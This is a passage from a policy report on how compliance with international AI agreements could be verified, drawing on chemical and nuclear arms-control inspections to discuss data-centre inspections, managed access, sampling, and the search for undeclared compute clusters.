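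Both papers find the on-chip methods unready for a treaty, and progress since then has mostly been on other methods. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that network taps needed designing, and Cankaya and colleagues have now specified one type. Power sensors were an open problem and have now been tested in the laboratory. Cryptographic proof, which was not one of Baker and colleagues' six layers, has since been applied to a 400-billion-parameter model. Comparable progress on verified chip designs or on detecting forged training records is harder to find.

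Private money has gone mainly into proofs of what a model produced. Businesses have a use for such proofs, since a customer may want to know that a provider hasn't switched to a cheaper model. Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in seed funding in August, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company describes its results as alpha-stage measurements on one H100, with texts of up to 16,000 tokens and integer arithmetic for the main calculations. Infobae reports that Attestable's system proves 53 to 77 tokens per second, for a different model from FlashProve's, and that the company hasn't published its code.

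Proofs about training have a smaller commercial market. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that have discussed proving how much computation a training run used. FlashProve is also still some way from a pilot. Its code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact, and Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into commercial Claude services. A pilot for arms control would need two parties who don't trust each other, a working data centre, and permission for each side to try to defeat the other's equipment.

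## Inspection on site and the protection of secrets

Most of these methods require someone to enter the data centre to fit a network tap, clamp a probe around a power cable or read a serial number. Arms control treaties provide for several kinds of visit. In a routine inspection, a team checks a declared site against its declaration. In resident monitoring, inspectors live beside a site and watch what leaves it. In a challenge inspection, a team goes at short notice to any place another state suspects, declared or not. In each case, inspectors may learn more about the host than the treaty entitles them to know.

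### Routine inspection of chemical plants

The OPCW's inspections of chemical plants are a close precedent for inspections of data centres, because private firms own most of the plants and nearly everything they make is harmless. The OPCW can inspect a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements also found in nerve and blister agents.

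Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Three were at plants of this type, and at one of them the inspectors analysed samples to check whether the work on site matched the declaration. The other two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. All five ended without unresolved issues.

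Sixty-six British organisations declared production of ordinary organic chemicals that year. At three visits a year, each could expect an inspection about once every 22 years, so routine visits would rarely catch a plant that broke the rules for a few months, and they are not designed to. The American Chemical Society describes them as cooperative events in which inspectors check the contents of declarations. By June 2014, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared.

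### Resident monitoring in Votkinsk and Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including the Soviet SS-20, which came from a factory at Votkinsk. The factory still shipped the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

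Each country could therefore station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the US defence agency that later ran such inspections.

According to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans built a two-mile double fence around the Utah plant and a single exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Soviet inspectors watched the departing traffic and patrolled the fence, but they inspected only missile stages and cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 m long and 1.02 m in diameter. This protected the company's other business, because a vehicle too small to hold a missile stage could leave unopened.

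At Votkinsk, the Americans also had the right to X-ray railcars with a machine called CargoScan. Twenty-one months after the treaty entered into force, the Soviet side still hadn't accepted the machine as ready. On 1 March 1990 the factory sent out a railcar carrying a missile and refused to let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched the car for eight days before factory officials removed it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The American commander used another treaty right to have the missile's canister opened, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested formally. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month.

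The right to open a canister gave the inspectors some evidence even while the two governments argued over the machine. An AI agreement that relies on network taps or attestation would need a similar fallback, such as the right to demand a re-run.

Inspectors used a different check at Soviet bases that were being converted from the SS-20 missile to the SS-25. The United States feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. An SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at two Soviet bases to obtain benchmarks. On later short-notice inspections, a team measured the neutrons outside each canister. The missile passed if the result was within 50%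 of the benchmark; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings.

The tolerance could be this wide because the difference was so large. If three warheads emit about three times as many neutrons as one, the reading from an SS-20 would have been some 200% above the SS-25 benchmark. The measurement also revealed little about the warheads except their number. Inspectors later used the same detectors under New START to confirm that objects declared as non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that Russia examined a new version built by American engineers for 30 days before approving it.

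A chip's secret key can also be used to prove its identity to an outsider. But as Help Net Security points out, a model's parameters give no external sign of how it will behave. Watching a gate also works better for chips than for models. Resident inspectors could stop servers from leaving, although they couldn't exempt ordinary traffic by size, because a single chip fits in a rucksack. But a model can be sent out by cable, and only something like the gateway device of Cankaya and colleagues would detect that.

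Resident monitoring also takes many people and can be hard on them. Thirty inspectors at each of 50 data centres would make 1,500, several times the number at the IAEA. Inspectors at Votkinsk worked 12-hour shifts, lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave. Private industry sometimes accepts having officials permanently on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, gives the example of American meat plants, which cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. However, those inspectors work for the plants' own government, and a foreign state's inspectors would be harder to accept.

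### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets most of the deadlines:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote |
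| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The host learns which site it is |
| Up to 36 hours after arrival | The host takes the team to the edge of the site, where it starts to monitor the exits |
| Up to 108 hours after arrival | The host gives the team access to the site |
| 84 hours | Longest possible inspection, unless the host agrees to more |

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have made accusations. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention and that Cuba had accused the United States. He expected any request to be influenced by politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

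The rules make the worry about intelligence worse, because a request has to include the appropriate information behind the suspicion, and the OPCW passes the request on to the accused state. The accuser may also gain little from an inspection. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find something as clear as filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which the accused state could dispute. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't use the procedure against a violator backed by a great power. These explanations come from experts, as governments rarely say why they did not request an inspection. The vote in the Executive Council is probably not the obstacle, since 31 of its 41 members would have to oppose an inspection to stop it.

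States also have less confrontational options. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, they should first try, whenever possible, to resolve doubts by consulting each other. After the chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW teams did visit undeclared Syrian sites in 2025, but at the invitation of the government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad's. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes those visits and mentions that staff still train for challenge inspections.

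By contrast, the INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and each used all 60. Neither had to accuse the other of anything, because the treaty gave them a fixed number of visits to use as they liked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes challenge inspections of data centres on the OPCW model, but a quota of visits that need no stated reason seems better, at least between two rivals with similar stakes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would instead have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. No one would have to make an accusation, but today's sensors give so many false alarms that they would trigger inspections constantly.

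The deadlines would also need to be shorter for AI. A host that used every hour the convention allows could have five days between learning the location and admitting the team. In that time, it could erase logs and carry a model out on hard drives. The chips would be harder to hide, because a cluster of 100,000 typically sits in about 12,500 servers, and the host would have to remove more than 100 servers an hour to clear them all in five days. So an inspection on this timetable might expose a large secret cluster but would probably not reveal what it had been used for.

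### Managed access

Managed access is the set of rules that lets a host protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden object or room is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

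Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable. They may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspicion, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Nationals of the accusing and accused states cannot serve on the team, though the accusing state may send an observer. Under the procedure discussed at the workshop that Tucker reported on, the host's staff would take photographs at the inspectors' request, in two copies, on instant film. The OPCW had excluded digital cameras because their images were too easy to alter.

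Several countries tested these rules on themselves. Tucker reports that after four years of trials at British government sites, John Walker of the Foreign Office concluded that hosts could provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Too much secrecy could raise suspicion. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had orders to gather intelligence, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding something. Hosts who seemed too helpful also made the inspectors suspicious.

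Some of these protections would transfer to data centres better than others. Covering machines would transfer well, because an inspector can still count them. Logging off the computers would transfer less well, because most of the evidence about a training run is on them, whereas a chemical inspector finds the evidence in pipes and tanks.

### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. The American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against it in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper concludes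 that data-centre inspections should cover only the largest clusters and be designed to protect trade secrets. Other causes of the collapse, according to Help Net Security, were the number of parties involved, the spread of biological research and the overlap between its civilian and military uses.

Industry doesn't always refuse inspections, and chemical companies accepted them under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. They were more willing than drug companies probably partly because a test for a listed chemical can give a yes or no without revealing how the plant makes its products. At a drug company, an inspector would need to examine the microbes and the process, which may themselves be secret. Similarly, inspectors could count an AI developer's chips without learning its secrets, but examining its model or training data could expose them. An agreement could therefore start with counting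 chips and add other checks as information barriers for them become available.

### What counting treaties can show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms, and an institution supplies the inspectors in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, an institution supplies the inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and sensors, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

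The direction of these differences is plausible, because exchanging visits is easier for two states than for a hundred, and a neutral team's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The exact ratios are less reliable because they rest on small counts. If all 99 mechanisms are either bilateral or multilateral, the percentages fit only 3 out of 61 and 18 out of 38. One more institutional mechanism among the 61 would reduce the tenfold gap to about sevenfold. The analysis doesn't give the counts behind the figure for remote monitoring.

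Counts of this kind also describe what treaties permit, which can differ from what inspectors do. A right to request challenge inspections qualifies as a mechanism even if nobody uses it. The counts do not show why institutions favour cameras, either. The reason may be that institutions have many sites and few staff, or that the IAEA monitors material that stays in one place for years. Both reasons would apply to a body that monitored chips.

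*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses the same database to score the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, scores 58.69, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. The researchers chose how much weight to give each feature, such as the depth of access, and other weights would change the ranking. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there are large exceptions, which the researchers attribute mainly to politics. The scores do not measure how likely any treaty's inspectors are to catch cheating.

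### A data-centre inspection, step by step

Nobody has yet inspected a data centre under an AI treaty. The most detailed procedure is the one that Avellar and Grunewald wrote for American export checks. With additions from arms control proposals, an inspection could go as follows:

1. The host sends a site plan, a map of the racks, a list of serial numbers, shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the building for hidden rooms that could house an undeclared cluster.
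2. On arrival, the team confirms the identity of its hosts and takes control of the exits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspecting items that leave and filming the site, so that nobody can move chips out of the way during the visit.
3. The team counts the chips in the server rooms and compares the total with the declaration.
4. It draws a random sample, reads the serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering on the labels and checks that the equipment works. For stronger proof, a running chip can sign a message with its key.
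5. It fits or checks seals and cameras, which cover the time until the next visit.
6. It writes a report that lists any discrepancies and the host's explanations, with photographs of the chips it verified.

The equipment check in the fourth step responds to a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers.

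How the team draws its sample matters as much as how large the sample is. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers and the owner has secretly replaced 1% of the servers. If the team checks one chip in each of 300 randomly chosen servers, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one replacement. If it checks all eight chips in each of 38 servers, it examines about as many chips but has only a 32% chance. At five minutes per server, four pairs of inspectors would need a little over six hours to check the 300 servers.

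Seals have a good record in nuclear safeguards. The IAEA has more than 23,000 of them at nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. But chips fail and need replacing, while people seldom need to open a container of stored plutonium. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians would swap 450 of the 100,000 chips each year, more than one a day. The seals would therefore have to go on individual servers, and cameras would have to record every repair.

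The convention's rules on managed access suggest what the host of such a visit could shield:

| Protection in the chemical convention | Counterpart in a data centre | What inspectors could still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment | Hide cabling and cooling designs but leave serial numbers visible | How many chips there are, and which ones |
| Logging off computers | Blank the operators' screens | The same, but not what the chips are doing |
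| Testing samples only for listed chemicals | Let a sealed device report only whether a job matches its declaration | Whether the job was the declared one, if both sides trust the device |
| Random choice of buildings | Let inspectors choose some of the halls | A probability that the rest are in order |

The last of these protections makes violations easier to miss. If inspectors may enter only 5 of 20 halls and one contains a violation, they have a 25% chance of choosing that hall. Over four visits, with the 5 halls chosen afresh each time, the chance rises to 68% if the violation lasts that long.

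Scher and Thiergart consider inspections with a chip registry and cameras technically feasible today but politically difficult, because of the access foreign inspectors would need. They suggest moving AI chips into fewer data centres, where the current owners could keep ownership and use of them. That would leave fewer sites to inspect, but governments might not want so much computing power in so few places.

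### Inspecting by video

Avellar and Grunewald also describe two ways to inspect chips remotely. In one, permanently installed cameras transmit from the data centre. Each camera is in view of another, so anyone who interferes with it is recorded, and each has a digital certificate that proves which device made the recording. In the other, an employee walks through the building with a camera and follows an auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to show a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code, so that the company can't play an old recording instead.

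They rate the effectiveness of both methods as medium and that of an in-person visit as high. Their main concern is that AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Unpredictable requests make faking harder. Adding a laser system that nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around stored items would also help, because a cheat would have to fake the video and the laser readings at once. Video could work well for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has few staff and mostly faces smugglers. A state with leading AI developers would be much better at faking it. Under a treaty, video would be more useful for following up on small discrepancies in the time between visits than for replacing the visits.

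### Finding the inspectors

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW limits employment to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result. At an AI inspectorate, such a limit would also put secrets at risk, because many inspectors would expect their next job to be at a company they had inspected. Longer contracts, and a waiting period before inspectors could join such a company, would reduce that risk but might make recruitment even harder.

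Much of the work doesn't require an AI researcher, since technicians can count servers, read serial numbers and check seals. At Votkinsk, an American contractor supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors, mainly to run and maintain the equipment under government supervision. Avellar and Grunewald propose accredited private auditors for export checks, but no accreditation system exists yet. For a treaty, the inspectorate rather than the inspected company would have to choose and pay the auditors.

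A smaller group would need to understand training runs well enough to question a developer's explanations. Fifty such specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, well under half the cost of the test-ban monitoring system. States could afford that, but an international civil service would find it awkward to pay some staff ten times as much as their colleagues.

Inspectorates might find it easier to keep outside experts on call. The OPCW cannot use outside experts for challenge inspections, and in 2002 it had no specialists in forensic computing and few interpreters who knew technical vocabulary. In a trial inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but no Portuguese and understood only about 75% of what they heard. An AI agreement could let the parties approve a list of outside experts in advance, so that a host could not delay an urgent inspection by objecting to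 them one at a time.

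## Searching for undeclared facilities

Inspectors can check a declared site by visiting it, but to confirm that a state has declared all its sites, they would have to rule out every other building in the country. The negotiators who wrote the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s mostly left this problem to others. According to experts cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, they expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought few states could build all the plants needed to make a bomb. They also doubted that governments would admit inspectors to undeclared places, and they knew of no good way for the IAEA to search. Within twenty years, Iraq had shown that neither the intelligence agencies nor the difficulty of building the plants could safely be relied on.

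### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In 1982 Iraq began secret work on uranium enrichment at the same site, in buildings it had not declared. Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The IAEA could call for a special inspection of other buildings, but it had never used that power anywhere, and no state gave it information that would have justified an inspection.

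Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands apart from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had used it in the Second World War, but experts later came to consider it unpromising. So during the Gulf War of 1991, analysts thought a large new plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, might be a centrifuge or missile factory. They learned how important it was by accident, when an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment.

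After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq's first nuclear declaration, on 27 April 1991, listed only material it had already reported to the IAEA, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The first inspection team to reach Tarmiya could not tell what the bombed main hall had contained. But about 130 one-megawatt transformers stood next to it, and that much power and the layout suggested uranium enrichment by electromagnetic separation. During the team's visit, a defector left Iraq and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge project of this kind.

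Surveillance also showed Iraqis repeatedly burying, digging up and moving large round objects that might have been parts of magnets. On 28 June, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound near Fallujah, but guards refused to let them in. Some of them climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy, although Iraqi security men fired on them. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes. At full capacity, which it never reached, Tarmiya could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

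National intelligence agencies and the defector told the inspectors where to look, and unlimited access let the inspectors prove what was there. Neither intelligence nor inspections had been enough alone. Intelligence agencies had misread Tarmiya, and the IAEA had visited Tuwaitha for years without discovering what was hidden there. Before the war, the IAEA's directors had refused on principle to work with intelligence agencies.

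Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, also credits the analysis of particles that inspectors wiped from surfaces in *Timeline Iraq*. He says the agency had uncovered most of the programme before its former supervisor, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, fled in August 1995. But Kamel's departure prompted Iraq to hand over large quantities of documents on centrifuges and weapon design that it had withheld for four years.

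### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, the first clue came from material the state had declared. Its initial report of 4 May 1992 listed some plutonium and liquid waste, which it said came from reprocessing spent fuel in 1990. Inspectors sampled both. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match in composition, but these did not. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the mismatch suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

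Inconsistencies in a first report are common, and the IAEA noted at the time that closer investigation normally clears them up. It resolved some minor ones in North Korea's case. To explain the major ones, it asked for more information and for access to two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General demanded access to the sites under the safeguards agreement's rules for special inspections, and North Korea refused again. Nearly ten years later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

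Laboratory analysis was decisive in this case, with help from states' tips about hidden sites. Inspectors had checked whether the state's declaration was correct and found that it was incomplete, but they could not determine how much plutonium was missing without access to places the state had not declared.

### The Additional Protocol and Natanz

The IAEA responded to these cases with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state then reports more places, even if they hold no nuclear material, such as other buildings on a nuclear site, closed facilities and workshops that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit the reported places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the state cannot provide access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another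 way, for example by giving access to a neighbouring location.

Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping a cloth over walls, floors or equipment. Handling uranium or plutonium releases tiny particles, which are very hard to clean up completely. A laboratory picks out single particles and measures their isotopes. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with 60% shows that somebody enriched uranium, though not necessarily in that room.

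The longer list of declarations also makes omissions more revealing. A state has little peaceful reason to hide a centrifuge workshop, so an undeclared one would strongly suggest secret enrichment even if it had never held uranium. Baute thinks Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. But each state has to accept the protocol separately, and the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared facilities only if that state has accepted it.

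Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol when its enrichment plant at Natanz came to light. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. It remains disputed whether the group discovered Natanz itself or learned of it from an intelligence service. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003. Their samples later showed particles of highly enriched uranium, which raised questions that took years to settle. Iran attributed the particles to contaminated equipment from abroad, and further analysis tended to support this for most of them.

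### Iraq without weapons

In Iraq after 1991, the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme, while the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Both withdrew their inspectors in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. According to the Arms Control Association, both described their work as unfinished, though the IAEA had made much more progress.

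No inspectors worked in Iraq for nearly four years. Commercial satellite images became available during this time, but Baute found them far from enough to show whether nuclear work was going on. In 2002 the IAEA also began reviewing contracts for exports to Iraq, but that was not enough either. He writes that outsiders took speculation and worst-case scenarios at face value because no findings from the ground contradicted them.

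Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, with a new commission, UNMOVIC, replacing UNSCOM. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that UNMOVIC and the IAEA made more than 350 visits in two months and found no weapons of mass destruction. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme after 247 inspections at 147 sites. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, he writes that the agency followed every intelligence lead it received and found nothing. He had also said the agency needed more time, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

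The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles. Its first leader was David Kay, the inspector from 1991, who concluded, "We were all wrong." In 2008 the US Senate Intelligence Committee reported on how the Bush administration had used intelligence. According to a chronology by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, the committee's chairman said that officials had presented claims as fact when they were unsubstantiated, contradicted or had no basis in intelligence.

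The inspectors had been much closer to the truth, but their position was hard to defend at the time. They could report only that they had found nothing so far, and governments that were sure the weapons existed could take this as proof that they were well hidden. More visits would have reduced the doubt only gradually.

### Relying on tips from states

Before 1991 intelligence agencies missed an Iraqi programme with 27,000 employees, and in 2002 some of them described programmes that no longer existed. Even so, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* calls their tips apparently irreplaceable for finding undeclared plants, because the IAEA has so few sources of its own. An inspectorate should therefore use a tip to decide where to look, and base its conclusion on what it finds there. Baute is especially wary of defectors, since they can embellish stories that are impossible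 to check from a distance.

Relying on tips will be harder for AI if the main parties are the United States and China, because many tips about one would come from the other. Either government might withhold what it knows to protect a source, or exaggerate a suspicion to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory. Reports from several countries would help only if they did not all come from the same informant.

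The inspectorate also needs to keep its own records of past inspections. By 2002 almost none of the senior members of the IAEA's Iraq team except the director had worked on the earlier inspections, but the team had kept databases of sites, equipment and people, which helped it address most of the states' concerns within three months. Baute regrets that the agency had not publicised its results from the 1990s, because by 2002 few policymakers knew about them.

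### A record without known failures

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also infers from the nuclear record that the challenges of verifying AI agreements could be manageable with enough preparation. As of 2023, the strongest widely used verification system of each type had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had several. The strongest systems were safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections under the later American-Russian missile treaties, and the monitoring network for nuclear tests.

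The record is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried to evade these systems. The paper describes Additional Protocols as nearly untested against secret nuclear weapons work. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying one, and inspectors detected some undeclared activity there by sampling three suspected sites. As with the detection of all six North Korean nuclear tests, a perfect record in so few cases is weak evidence that the chance of detection is high. States that plan to cheat may also be the least willing to accept a protocol.

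Undetected violations would not appear in the record. The paper argues that there are probably few, because a state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has a reason to reveal them, and new governments sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. The first argument is weaker for AI, because a state could use a secretly trained model for research or cyber operations for years without announcing it.

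Even the IAEA's stronger safeguards system is slow. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. That pace would be hard to accept for AI, since a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in weeks.

### Finding data centres from outside

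Like Tarmiya, a large data centre needs far more electricity than most buildings of its size. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so it also needs a lot of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres but typically has cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

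Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary buildings. The last column of the table assumes the same 40% utilisation as the earlier examples.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a small building | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 290 days |
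| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 8 years |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one such study can show what is possible but not the smallest size that can be detected, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site of the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

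As chips improve, a site below the megawatt limit will also be able to hold more computing power. If a new chip does twice as much work per watt, a site just below 10 megawatts can hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A search program would produce false leads, too. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand large buildings, a country with 500,000 of them would have 500 false leads.

Electricity records could narrow the list, because data centres use power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. To get the records, an outsider would also need the cooperation of the power companies or a way to spy on them.

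Inspectors would then have to visit the remaining places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Fifty teams could visit all 1,325 in a year if each team made about one visit every two weeks. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 sites are above 0.1 megawatts, and at the upper end each team would have to make 600 visits a year. These estimates include only known data centres.

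An AI agreement could copy the Additional Protocol by requiring owners to declare sites well below the size it restricts. If they had to declare every site above one megawatt, an undeclared five-megawatt cluster would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove that it had trained a model. The parties should include a right to visit undeclared sites from the start, since the IAEA got its stronger powers only after a near-disaster and has had to negotiate them with each state ever since.

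### Sales records and witnesses

Chip sales records can reveal that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests comparing a region's imports with the needs of its declared data centres, and having banks report unusual payments for AI hardware. In one precedent it cites, a bank's report of a suspicious transaction exposed an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized over $100 million.

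Iraq had evaded this kind of scrutiny because its separators used components that any research laboratory could buy. Their large iron parts were cast in Europe in a rough form that raised no suspicion, then finished in Iraq. Sales of advanced AI chips are easier to follow because the chips are much more distinctive. However, sales records identify the buyer more often than the building where the chips are kept, so they work best when combined with images or witnesses.

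Whistleblowers could reveal the location of an undeclared facility. The American securities regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case about misuse of customers' money, and three people who had reported the misuse later shared $83 million. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that both could also help check how a model was trained or how many chips a factory made.

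Insiders are more likely to expose a hidden site when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one report that year is 87%, but with 20 it is only 18%. Small sites employ few people, so they are again the hardest to find.

Iraq's experience shows the risk of relying on numbers like these. Thousands of people worked on its programme for years, but no state gave the IAEA a report from any of them that led to an inspection. Many probably didn't know what they were building, and those who did had good reason to fear Saddam Hussein's government. A protected channel for reports would help little if employees could not reach it safely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular in-person interviews, which would let employees talk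 without having to make contact themselves. Inspectors would need to choose whom they interview. Until August 1995, Iraq usually offered inspectors a single "spokesperson" for each technical area, and they made much more progress once they could question everyone involved.

### Small, scattered and unusual sites

A state could try to avoid detection by spreading a training run over several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Spreading out the run would slow communication between the chips, and each extra site would add another chance of discovery. If ten sites each had an independent 20% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be 89%. Finding one would not reveal the rest, but it would justify a much wider search.

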